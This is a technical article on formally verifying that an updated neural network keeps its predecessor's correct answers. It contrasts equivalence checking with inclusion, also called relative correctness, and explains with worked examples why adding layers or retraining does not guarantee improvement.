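# Verifying that a retrained or extended neural network is at least as good as its predecessor

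## Two networks as functions, and why equivalence is the wrong test for an improvement

The owner of a neural network often replaces it with a new version, which may be retrained on newer data, extended with more layers, shrunk for a cheaper device or repaired after a user reports a fault. The owner usually wants the new network to keep whatever the old one got right and, ideally, to get more right. A good test score for the new network alone can't establish this, because the requirement concerns both networks. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that proves statements about networks mathematically. Its standard way to compare two networks is to prove that they are equivalent, meaning that they give the same or nearly the same answers. Equivalence is a sensible requirement for a compressed copy, but it is the wrong one for a network that should be better than its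 predecessor, because a better network has to answer differently somewhere.

### A classifier as a function

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function h to every resulting number:

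output of the layer = h(W · input + b)

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a very common activation function. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training adjusts the weights and biases. Once training stops, the network is an ordinary mathematical function.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

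ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds any amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. Bollig compares it with a second network of the same shape but with less tidy weights, which approximates the maximum well on only some inputs. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), but 107.9 for (100, 0), which is almost 8 too high and could not be predicted from the first three results.

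A classifier has one output per class, its score for that class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Many classifiers end with a softmax step, which turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Softmax leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so the scores alone determine which class wins. To compare the right class with a rival, we use the margin, which is the right class's score minus the rival's. *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024) derives this difference by taking the logarithm of the ratio of two softmax probabilities. The denominators cancel, leaving the difference of the scores. The network is right when its margin is positive against every rival. If the right class scores 2 and its closest rival scores 1, the margin is 1, and softmax makes the right class about 2.7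 times as probable as the rival.

With two classes, a single output z is enough. The network classifies an input as "positive" when z reaches a threshold, here zero, so z itself is the margin of "positive" over "negative".

### From a test set to a region

A test set of ten thousand images gives information about ten thousand inputs. Verification makes a claim about a whole region, which normally contains infinitely many. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes such claims with a precondition, which picks out the inputs, and a postcondition, which the outputs must satisfy. The most studied example is local robustness. Take a picture x of a handwritten 7, made of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and let every pixel move by up to δ = 0.1. The network is robust at x if

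for every x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ δ in each pixel: score of "7" at x′ > score of every other digit at x′.

A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition. Verification tools search for a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists.

A sound checker never accepts a false property, while a complete checker always determines whether the property holds, given enough time. Completeness requires a lot of computation because each ReLU has two modes, passing its input on or outputting zero. A region may leave many units undecided, and each one doubles the number of possible combinations. The exact problem is NP-hard, which means that every known method can become impractically slow in the worst case. Verifiers therefore either approximate or, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes, use more computation to give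 complete answers.

A verifier can use approximation and still be sound. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which replaces the ReLU function with a straight-sided envelope that contains it and then propagates the whole input region through the network. The resulting set includes every output the network can produce and some it cannot. If the whole set satisfies the postcondition, so does the network. If it does not, the offending output may be an artefact of the envelope, and the checker must split the input region into smaller pieces or stop without a verdict.

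The scoring rules of the field's annual competition reflect these priorities. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct proof or valid counterexample scored 10 points, an "unknown" or timeout scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −150. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though the vision transformers had only two or three layers.

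Even a sound tool's proof can fail for the deployed network when two scores nearly tie, because many tools assume exact real arithmetic while the network computes with rounded numbers. The organisers could not remove this problem, so they settled for checking every counterexample in one fixed software environment.

The postcondition is hard to specify because nobody can write down a formula for "this picture shows a dog". Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Robustness avoids this problem by taking the known label of one picture and assuming that its near neighbours share it. Equivalence instead uses another network's outputs as the reference.

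### Properties of one run and of two

To check local robustness at a picture with a known label, one can examine each perturbed input separately, running the network once and seeing whether the class is right. For other properties, only a comparison of two runs can reveal a violation. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives the example of robustness over all inputs, which requires similar answers on every pair of nearby inputs. Monotonicity also takes two runs to violate. An example is the rule that a higher income, all else equal, must never turn a loan approval into a refusal.

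Properties of this kind are relational. Comparing an old network with a new one involves a run of each network on the same input. Suppose the new network's output is always exactly 0.05 above the old one's, and the old one's output ranges from −0.6 to 0.4 over the region. Computing the two ranges separately would show only that the difference lies between −0.95 and 1.05, because it ignores the shared input. Baninajjar and colleagues prove in general that combining separately computed ranges remains sound but can only lose precision.

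Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, had no direct way to express a question about two networks. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 assumed a single network, so users merged two networks into one file and verified the merged network, which nobody deploys. In version 2.0, a query can name several networks and declare that two of them have the same structure but different weights, as is typical after retraining. A solver can then reuse what it has deduced about one network when it analyzes the other.

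### Two kinds of equivalence

Let f be the old network, g the new one and X the set of inputs under consideration. The networks are ε-equivalent on X if

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X,

where ‖·‖ measures the size of the difference, often as the largest gap in any single output. They are Top-1 equivalent on X if

argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ gᵢ(x) for every x in X,

that is, if the same class always comes out on top. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, recommend ε-equivalence for regression, where the output is a quantity, and Top-1 equivalence for classification. Neither implies the other. Multiply all scores by ten and every class stays the same while the outputs move far apart; shift a near tie by a hair and the class changes while the outputs barely move.

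*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) notes that top-1 equivalence holds across a series of releases if it holds for each update, but ε-equivalence may not. With ε = 0.05, two successive updates that each raise an output by 0.04 both pass, yet the third version's output differs from the first's by 0.08.

Both definitions are used mainly for compression. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes several forms of it. Pruning removes weights or channels that contribute little to the output. Quantization stores numbers at lower precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits. Distillation trains a small "student" network to match the outputs of a large "teacher". In each case the owner already trusts the large network and wants the same behaviour for less money, so equivalence is a natural requirement. *CEG4N*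 (2022), a method for choosing how coarsely to quantize a network, uses Top-1 equivalence as that requirement.

Even this is a severe requirement. In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues could find only one study of equivalence, which covered networks with binary weights, and called the subject "mostly uncharted". Teuber and colleagues proved in 2024 that finding a violation of Top-1 equivalence is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as was already known for ε-equivalence, so the worst case is as hard as verifying one network. Equivalence will also almost never hold if the inputs are unrestricted. Albarghouthi calls such agreement "highly unlikely in practice" and adds that most combinations of pixels are noise whose class is of no interest. Practical checks restrict X to regions around realistic inputs.

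### What happens when the new network is better

Suppose the old network misclassifies some input x and the new one classifies it correctly. Their classes differ at x, so this single correction rules out Top-1 equivalence on any region that contains x. A proof of Top-1 equivalence on a region therefore guarantees that the new network repeats every error the old one makes there.

Researchers also propose equivalence checking for uses other than compression. Eleftheriadis and colleagues list replacing a network that must withstand adversarial inputs, and Teuber and colleagues list retraining. If the old network misclassifies certain perturbed images and the owner retrains it to fix exactly those errors, the new network fails Top-1 equivalence on any region that includes those images.

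A one-dimensional example shows how little the test can distinguish. Let the input x be uniformly distributed on [0, 1], let the right class be "positive" when x ≥ 0.5, and let a network answer "positive" when its output is at least 0. The old network is f(x) = x − 0.6, a single layer with weight 1 and bias −0.6. It switches to "positive" too late and is wrong on [0.5, 0.6). There are three candidates to replace it:

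- A(x) = x − 0.55
- B(x) = x − 0.45
- C(x) = f(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Retraining might produce A or B, which have the same layer with a new bias. C keeps the old network intact and adds one ReLU unit, which outputs zero below 0.5 and raises the network's output steeply above it. From 0.5 onwards, C(x) = 11x − 5.6, which reaches zero at x = 5.6/11, or about 0.509.

| Network | Wrong on | Share of inputs wrong | Class differs from f on | Largest output gap to f |
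|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | [0.5, 0.6) | 10% | – | – |
| A | [0.5, 0.55) | 5% | [0.55, 0.6) | 0.05 |
| B | [0.45, 0.5) | 5% | [0.45, 0.6) | 0.15 |
| C | [0.5, 0.509) | 0.9% | [0.509, 0.6) | 5 |

None of the three is Top-1 equivalent to f. A verifier that compares A with f could return the counterexample x = 0.57, where f gives −0.03 and A gives 0.02. This counterexample is valid, but A is right at that input and f is wrong. For B, the verifier might return x = 0.47, where f is right and B is wrong. Both comparisons return "violated" because the query doesn't include the correct class. Leaving it out makes equivalence convenient to state, but it also means the test can't distinguish a repair from a new fault.

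ε-equivalence allows some change, but it restricts corrections as much as new errors. If a wrong class leads the right one by m, a correction has to shift the margin by at least m, so at least one of the two scores must move by m/2 or more. An ε of m/2 or less, measured on the largest gap, rules the correction out. It also prevents a right answer that leads by m from becoming wrong. Confident answers therefore stay the same, whether right or wrong, while near ties may flip in either direction. In the example, A passes for any ε above 0.05 and B for any ε above 0.15, while C, by far the most accurate of the three, passes only above 5, so any tolerance that admits C also admits B.

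Top-1 equivalence separates the candidates as an owner would want if we check it only on the inputs that f classifies correctly, [0, 0.5) and [0.6, 1]. A and C agree with f everywhere in this region, while B disagrees on [0.45, 0.5). This restricted test amounts to inclusion, the requirement that the new network be right wherever the old one was. But choosing the region requires knowing the right answers, which equivalence had seemed to make unnecessary.

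## Inclusion: the new network is right wherever the old one was

Restricting Top-1 equivalence to the inputs that f classifies correctly separated A and C from B. To turn that restricted test into a definition, we need a specification. Let S(x) be the set of answers that the specification accepts for input x. For a clear picture of a handwritten 7, S(x) contains only "7". A network is right on x if its answer belongs to S(x), and its correct set on a region X is

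correct(f) = {x in X : the answer of f at x belongs to S(x)}.

The new network g satisfies inclusion on X if correct(f) ⊆ correct(g), or, written out,

for every x in X: if f is right on x, then g is right on x.

g may give any output on inputs that f gets wrong. A single input that f gets right and g gets wrong, called a negative flip, is a counterexample to inclusion. Baninajjar and colleagues call this relation "formal local implication" when X is a small region around a sample.

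In the one-dimensional example, A and C therefore satisfy inclusion, while B fails it although it halves the error rate.

### Order properties

Inclusion is reflexive and transitive. If A is right wherever f is right, and C is right wherever A is right, then C is right wherever f is right. Proving inclusion for each update in a series therefore proves it between the first network and the last, provided that the region and the specification stay the same. The same does not follow for ε-equivalence, which is not transitive.

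Inclusion leaves many pairs of networks incomparable, whereas accuracy can rank any two. B is right on [0.5, 0.6), where f is wrong, and wrong on [0.45, 0.5), where f is right, so neither correct set contains the other. B is incomparable with A and C for the same reason.

If inclusion holds in both directions, the two correct sets are equal, but the networks can still give different outputs. For example, both may misclassify a cat, one as a dog and the other as a fox. Their outputs can also differ when both are right, if the specification accepts several answers. Equal correct sets guarantee the same class on every input only when there are two classes and each input has exactly one right answer.

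Two other relations have similar names. Inclusion of function classes concerns what networks of a given shape could compute. A network of C's shape can compute anything that f's single layer can, because setting the extra unit's outgoing weight to zero removes its effect. Training such a network could still produce B, which fails inclusion. Output containment compares the sets of values that two networks produce over a whole region. On [0, 1], the outputs of f and of D(x) = 0.4 − x both range from −0.6 to 0.4, but D takes those values in reverse order and is wrong on 90% of inputs. C satisfies inclusion even though its output reaches 5.4, which is outside that range.

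### Relative correctness in programs

Programmers face the same problem, because most programs contain faults and a change that removes one may introduce another. Ali Mili's group at the New Jersey Institute of Technology studies inclusion for programs and calls it relative correctness. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016) treats a specification as a set of pairs, each joining an input to an acceptable output. A program's competence domain, which is the same as its correct set, is the set of inputs on which it satisfies the specification. One program is "more-correct" than another if its competence domain contains the other's, even if the two domains are equal.

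*Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) ranks ten small programs this way. Each takes a natural number s and should return a number between s² and s³. A program that always returns 0 is right only for s = 0, and one that always returns 1 is right only for s = 1, so the two are incomparable. A program that returns s itself is right for both inputs, so it improves on both programs. Squaring s, cubing it, and averaging the square and the cube are each right for every s, so these three programs are equally correct, even though they return 4, 8 and 6 for s = 2.

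Benabdelali and colleagues also point out that a more-correct program is more reliable under any probability distribution of inputs. The converse also holds, because if g is wrong on even one input x that f got right, f is more accurate under a distribution concentrated on x. Inclusion therefore means that g is at least as accurate as f under every distribution. B lacks this guarantee. When inputs are spread evenly over [0.4, 0.52] instead of [0, 1], B is wrong on 42% of them and f on 17%.

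The older criterion for replacing one program with another is refinement. Diallo and colleagues report that one program refines another exactly when it is more-correct with respect to every specification, and they consider this more than a developer needs. In their example, a program must add y to x. One version uses a loop that also counts y down to zero, while a simpler version adds y in one step and leaves y unchanged. The simpler version is as correct for the task, but it does not refine the loop because it lacks the side effect of setting y to zero, which the task does not require.

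By the same reasoning, top-1 equivalence is a special case of inclusion, in which the specification accepts only the single answer the old network gives to each input. The old network is always right under this specification, so inclusion requires the new network to give the same answer on every input.

Relative correctness also makes proof useful for software that is still partly wrong. Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016) note in *Relative correctness* that developers traditionally prove correct programs and test incorrect ones, but that a proof can also show that one incorrect program improves on another. This applies to large classifiers, which nearly always make some errors.

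*Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013), by a group led from Microsoft Research, develops a similar idea for automated tools. An assertion is a condition in a program's code that must hold whenever execution reaches it, for example that a memory address is valid. The method looks for an input on which the old version passes all its assertions and the new version fails one. If there is none, the new version is relatively correct. Lahiri and colleagues argue that developers can often prove this at "significantly lower cost" than full correctness.

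The example is a procedure that copies text into a buffer. Before copying each character, it checks whether any text remains and whether there is room for it. The faulty version looks at the text first, so it may read memory it should not. The repaired version checks for room first. Proving the repaired version safe on its own requires specifying the bounds of both buffers, how they relate to the stated size, and what stays true on every pass through the loop. The relative proof only has to show that, from the same starting state, the repaired version accesses only locations that the faulty one also accesses. Checking the reverse finds a counterexample at size zero, which is the original bug.

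Lahiri and colleagues verified seven such repairs, and only one needed a hint written by hand. They also compared warnings about null pointers in 127 altered versions of small C programs, unrolling each loop only twice. Checking the new version alone produced warnings in 110 of them. The strictest of the differential checks that analysed procedures separately produced warnings in 50. In *Verification Modulo Versions* (2014), Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues extracted conditions that must hold in every successful run of the old program and assumed them when checking the new one. This cut alarms by 72.6% on three open-source projects.

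Verifying relative correctness takes less work but guarantees less, since a relatively correct program may keep every old fault. The reduction in work depends on the two versions being similar. It is less certain for neural networks because retraining may change every weight, whereas an edit to a program usually leaves most lines unchanged.

Random choices complicate the definition. Lahiri and colleagues count an error if some run of the old version passes and some run of the new version fails on the same input. Under this definition, a program that passes on some runs and fails on others with the same input is not even relatively correct with respect to itself. They avoid this by giving both versions the same sequence of choices. Diallo and colleagues instead include an input in the competence domain if the program can produce an acceptable output for it. On those inputs, they also require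 that the new program produce no wrong output that the old one could not. An owner comparing networks that sample their outputs has to choose between these approaches.

### Inclusion where the user trusts the system

A doctor uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, whether a patient will return to hospital after discharge. After a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version with 98% accuracy that makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor, unaware of this, follows its bad advice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, use this example to motivate a weaker form of inclusion. Let m(x) be true if the user trusts the system on input x. An update is locally compatible if

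for every x: if m(x) is true and f is right on x, then g is right on x.

If m is true everywhere, this is full inclusion, which they call global compatibility. A globally compatible update is locally compatible for every pattern of trust. This matters because a developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them has learned to rely on.

Bansal and colleagues measured the effect on people by paying online workers to play a game in which they sorted objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI assistant. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and having the answer computed instead earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so workers who accepted all its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, they had to learn where it failed, for instance on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy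 to 85%. After a compatible update, the assistant failed only on a subset of the old cases, such as small blue squares, whereas after an incompatible one it also failed on objects it had previously got right.

Teams with the compatible update did better than teams with no update, and teams with the incompatible update did worse. The incompatible assistant was still a better adviser than its predecessor for a newcomer, since accepting all its advice would have earned an average of 1 cent per round. The teams using it did worse because of what the workers had learned about the predecessor. The experimenters had made the labels random so that nobody could judge the objects independently. The harm could be smaller where users have expertise, since a doctor, for example, might notice some bad advice.

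Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which patients would die in hospital, first on 200 patient records and then on 5,000. The second version was better overall at separating patients who died from those who survived, but it was right on only 40% of the cases that the first had got right.

### Who decides what is right

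Inclusion depends on S(x), which is as hard to write down as any other postcondition for images. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) defines the ground truth as a set of possible true values for each feasible input, a set that in general nobody can compute directly. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) add in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the set of inputs a network will meet in operation usually has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute, as in local robustness, is a set of small regions around labelled examples. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this practice "data as specification" and criticises it as too limited.

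Extending a label to a whole region can also make the specification false. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also examined a digit classifier that was proven to give the original label for 87% of test images, even when every pixel changed by up to 0.4. They altered images within that limit so that people read them as a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand.

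An inclusion check may therefore reject a correction. Suppose the region around a 3 contains an image that people read as a 5. If the old network classifies that image as a 3 and the new one classifies it as a 5, the check reports a lost answer. Smaller regions reduce this risk but cover fewer inputs. Drawing the regions correctly is also difficult. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

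Images that show no digit, which Tramèr and colleagues put in a "garbage class", cause less trouble. If the specification accepts no answer for such an image, neither network is right, and if it accepts every answer, both are. Either way, inclusion holds for that image whatever the new network answers.

One way to obtain reliable answers is to generate the inputs. *Generate and Verify* (2020) places a generator network in front of the network under test. The generator turns scene settings, such as the position of an object, into an image, so the settings supply the right answer for every image in a continuous range. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses specially trained "specification networks" as stand-ins for correctness and suggests that regulators might supply them. Regulators would then decide what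 counts as right, but any error in their network would become part of that definition.

If a label is wrong, a new network can lose a true answer that the old one gave and still pass the inclusion test, but it fails if it corrects a wrong label that the old one had learned. A label can also be too narrow. If a photograph shows both a dog and a ball but the data set accepts only "dog", a change from "dog" to "ball" counts as a loss. When S(x) contains both answers, the new network can give either. Diallo and colleagues make the same point about programs, where a more-correct version may behave differently on inputs that the old one handled well, as long as its behaviour is also acceptable.

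When the owner adds classes between versions, the old network can't be right on pictures of the new ones, so inclusion constrains only pictures of the original classes. Keeping the old network's right answers on those pictures is still hard. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured the losses on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes. A network trained on only some of the classes misclassified 33.3% of their test images. One trained on all 100 classes, with no special precautions, misclassified 40.4% of the same images, and 14% of the images went from right to wrong. Ricci and colleagues attribute such losses partly to smaller margins, because more classes have to fit in the same space.

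If the owner splits "dog" into breeds, answers that used to be right become wrong. The simplest solution is to judge both networks by the new specification, under which "dog" is no longer a correct answer that the new network must preserve. An owner who still has customers for the old categories can instead require inclusion under the old specification and, separately, good performance under the new one. Diallo and colleagues describe a software upgrade in the second way.

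Inclusion also treats all errors alike. Suppose a driving system's old network mistakes a lorry for a bus and the new one mistakes it for open road. Both answers are wrong, so inclusion permits the change. If the owner can assign a cost to each answer, a stronger condition rules it out:

for every x in X: cost of g's answer at x ≤ cost of f's answer at x.

Plain inclusion is the special case where right answers get a penalty of 0 and wrong ones get a penalty of 1. A refusal to answer can be given a penalty between the two. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lets a model that answers questions about images abstain. It counts each right answer replaced by an abstention as a loss and takes that loss into account when setting the threshold for abstaining.

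Finally, the old network may have been right by luck. Suppose 1,000 blurred pictures each show one of two classes, and the old network in effect guesses and gets 500 right. The new network is right on 90% of the pictures, independently of those guesses. It will get about 50 of those 500 wrong, and the probability that it gets all 500 right is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. The new network will therefore almost certainly fail the inclusion requirement, even though it cuts the error rate from 50% to 10%.

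### Whether inclusion is too strict

The blurred pictures illustrate the main objection to inclusion, which is that under it one lost answer outweighs any number of gains. Bansal and colleagues call global compatibility "a nice ideal" that is hard to satisfy in practice. The difficulty persists in large models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies language-model updates that turn some right answers wrong even though overall performance may improve.

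An owner can tolerate a limited number of losses. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes earlier work by Xie and colleagues that trains the new network under a limit on the rate of negative flips, either zero or a chosen constant. With a non-zero limit, the guarantee is no longer transitive, so losses can add up over successive updates. If each of ten updates may lose 1% of all inputs, up to 10% of all inputs may be ones that the original got right and the tenth version gets wrong. The limit also doesn't restrict which inputs are lost, so the whole 1% could come from elderly patients.

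Weighting the errors addresses that second problem. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective:

new objective = L + λ · D

L is the ordinary training loss, and D is the same loss counted only on examples that the old network got right, so those examples weigh 1 + λ times as much as the others. In the experiments, raising λ at first made the new classifier more compatible with little drop in performance, and later with a larger drop. An owner can give elderly patients more weight in the same way. But with any fixed weights, enough improvement on some inputs can still make up for worse results on others. Choosing the weights amounts to choosing one distribution of inputs, while inclusion covers every distribution. The objection is therefore strongest when the owner knows which inputs will arrive and how much harm each error does, and weaker when the mix of inputs may shift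 after deployment.

The owner can restrict inclusion to the region that matters and still require it to hold exactly there. The region might be the inputs where the user trusts the system, the inputs where the old network's margin was large enough that it was unlikely to be right by luck, or a list of protected cases, such as faults that customers have reported and engineers have fixed. Inclusion remains transitive as long as the region stays the same from one update to the next. If the region depends on the old network's margins, the owner has to fix it using the first version's margins, because a later version may have small margins on inputs where the first had large ones. A finite list needs no proof, since the owner can run both networks on every case. Protecting all small variations of those cases does require verification, because there are infinitely many of them.

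## Why adding layers or retraining should not make a network worse, and where the argument fails

Owners often assume that a larger or further-trained network will keep its predecessor's right answers without special precautions. For a larger network, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The larger network can compute every function that the smaller one can.
2. Training finds a function that does at least as well on the training objective.
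3. A function that does better on the training objective also does better, on average, on new inputs.
4. A network that does better on average loses none of the old right answers.

If all four were true, inclusion would come for free. Only the first holds in general.

### Fitting the old network inside the new one

Suppose we insert a layer into a finished network. The network's function stays the same if the new layer passes every value on unchanged. A single ReLU unit can't do this for negative numbers, which it replaces with zero, but a pair of units can:

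x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

When x is 3, the units output 3 and 0, and the difference is 3. When x is −2, they output 0 and 2, and the difference is −2. Values from an earlier ReLU are never negative, so each needs only one unit.

The construction is even simpler in networks made of residual blocks. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to its own input:

y = x + W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)

When every weight in W₂ is zero, y equals x, whatever W₁ contains. The same idea works for a layer that gains extra units, as in C. Written with a variable coefficient c, C is

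f(x) + c · ReLU(x − 0.5),

and with c = 0 it is f.

The larger network can therefore compute every function the smaller one can. This proof covers only extensions. A redesigned network with some narrower layers may be unable to compute the old function, even if it has more weights in total.

### Whether training finds a function at least as good

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used this construction to argue that a deeper network should never have a higher training error than a shallower one, but their experiments showed that it often does. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a plain network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error on validation images from 27.94% to 28.54%.

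Overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on others, does not explain the problem, because the 34-layer network also had the higher error on the training images throughout training. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. Kaiming He and colleagues checked that the training signal was not fading as it passed through the layers, and conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly.

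Adding residual connections, which bring no extra weights, reversed the order, and the error was 27.88% with 18 layers and 25.03% with 34. A residual block computes the identity when its weights are zero, while a plain layer has to learn it like any other function. Residual connections don't always remove the problem entirely. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) found that in simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 without residual connections and 1.5 with them.

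All these networks started from random weights, so they had to learn any identity layers. The owner of a trained network can instead add identity layers directly, train from there, and revert if the training loss ends up higher. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fallback of this kind. It compares the trained network with a slightly altered copy of the old one and keeps whichever has the lower training loss. Such a rule makes the second premise true, but the owner may end up with the network they started from.

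Whether training can improve on that starting point depends on what the new layer can contribute. In C, the added unit outputs zero below 0.5, so c affects only inputs whose right class is "positive". A standard training loss for those inputs is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the network's output, and it falls as z rises. Raising c from zero therefore lowers the loss. The extended network switches to "positive" at

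x = 0.5 + 0.1/(1 + c),

which is 0.6 for c = 0, 0.55 for c = 1 and about 0.509 for c = 10. If the added unit were ReLU(x − 2) instead, it would output zero on all of [0, 1] and no value of c would help.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this for residual blocks that start with zero output weights. A small first training step lowers the loss if and only if the average product of the block's internal features and the loss gradient at that layer is nonzero. They also added blocks one at a time to residual networks for CIFAR-10, and the gains disappeared once the layers' gradients became small.

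### From training loss to expected performance

The third premise also failed in experiments by He and colleagues. Their residual networks with 110 and 1,202 layers reached similar training errors, but test error was 6.43% for the 110-layer network in its best run and 7.93% for the 1,202-layer network. This time they attributed the difference to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 training images.

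Cheng and colleagues derive a condition under which the gain carries over to new inputs. With high probability,

expected loss of new network ≤ expected loss of old network − gain + 2ε.

The gain combines the improvement the new block makes possible with whatever training adds. ε is an upper bound on the difference between the training loss and the expected loss of any network of the new shape, and it shrinks as the training set grows. The inequality guarantees an improvement only if the gain exceeds 2ε. If the gain is 0.02 and ε is 0.03, the inequality still allows the expected loss to rise by up to 0.04.

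Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) prove in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* that more training data can make even very simple models worse on average. In their example, a model predicts y as h · x and chooses its one weight h to minimise the squared error on its training examples. The data distribution has just two points, x = 1 and x = 0.1, and the right value of y is 1 for both. Suppose that x = 1 turns up once in 1,000 draws.

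A model trained only on the common point sets h = 10. It predicts perfectly for x = 0.1 but is wrong by 9 for x = 1, so its expected loss is 0.001 × 81 = 0.081. If the training set includes the rare point, that point's larger x dominates the fit, h drops to about 1, and the expected loss rises to about 0.8. The chance of including the rare point is 0.1% with one training example and almost 0.2% with two. Averaged over all possible training sets, the expected loss rises from 0.0817 with one example to 0.0824 with two.

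The general theorem covers linear models that minimise the squared, absolute or hinge loss (the hinge loss is common for classifiers). For any training set size, there are distributions for which one more example makes the expected loss worse. These models minimise their training loss exactly, so the second premise holds and only the third fails. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that more data will not make the expected loss worse, but it does not imply that large networks usually get worse with more data, and the effect in the example is tiny.

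More data can also hurt in other ways. Loog and colleagues describe "peaking", where the error of some classifiers rises as the number of examples approaches the number of input dimensions, and "dipping", where a classifier does best at some finite sample size and never does as well with more. Dipping can occur when the model can't represent the best possible rule and training minimises something other than the error rate. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) adds that regularisation, the usual remedy for overfitting, can make these problems worse. One defence is to replace the old model only when a statistical test favours the new one. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) proves that this can make average performance improve steadily with high probability.

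These results assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. When they don't, the ranking of two networks can reverse, as it did for B and f on [0.4, 0.52]. According to earlier work described in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), larger pretrained models do better on data unlike their training data, but larger models without pretraining do worse on rare subgroups.

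### Why a better average is not enough

Even if the expected performance does improve, inclusion doesn't follow. B halves f's error rate but loses some of its right answers. In general,

new error rate = old error rate − share corrected + share lost,

which for B is 10% − 10% + 5%. The error rate falls whenever the corrections outnumber the losses, however many losses there are. All it provides is an upper limit, because each lost answer is one of the new network's errors. A network with a 5% error rate can have lost at most 5% of inputs, and only an error rate of zero would guarantee inclusion.

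*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* finds that larger language models also do worse than smaller ones on some individual inputs. Comparing one model of each size would not have been enough to show this, because individual predictions are noisy and a smaller model may be right by chance where a larger one is wrong.

### Extensions that begin as exact copies

Starting training from the old network's function addresses the problem that He and colleagues found, and researchers have found ways to do this for most kinds of network. A function-preserving extension is a larger network that computes exactly the old function before training continues. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced two such extensions, mainly to avoid training each new design from scratch.

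One way to widen a layer without changing the network's output is to copy one of its units, including all its incoming weights, and divide the outgoing weights by the number of copies, counting the original. If a unit outputs 3 and has an outgoing weight of 4, it contributes 12 to the next layer. Two copies with outgoing weights of 2 contribute 6 each, so the total is the same. A network can be deepened by inserting a layer whose weight matrix is the identity. This works after a ReLU layer but not with some other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, which would distort the values passing through.

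A copied unit may add nothing to the network, because two identical units with identical outgoing weights receive identical updates and can stay identical forever. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copies unless training already involves enough randomness to separate them. The new network matches the old one only approximately when noise is added.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Network Morphism*, objected that identity layers consist almost entirely of zeros, which is a poor starting point for training. They split an existing weight matrix G into two matrices whose product is G, so that two layers with mostly non-zero weights do the work of one. Between these layers they place an activation function of the form

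(1 − a) · φ(x) + a · x,

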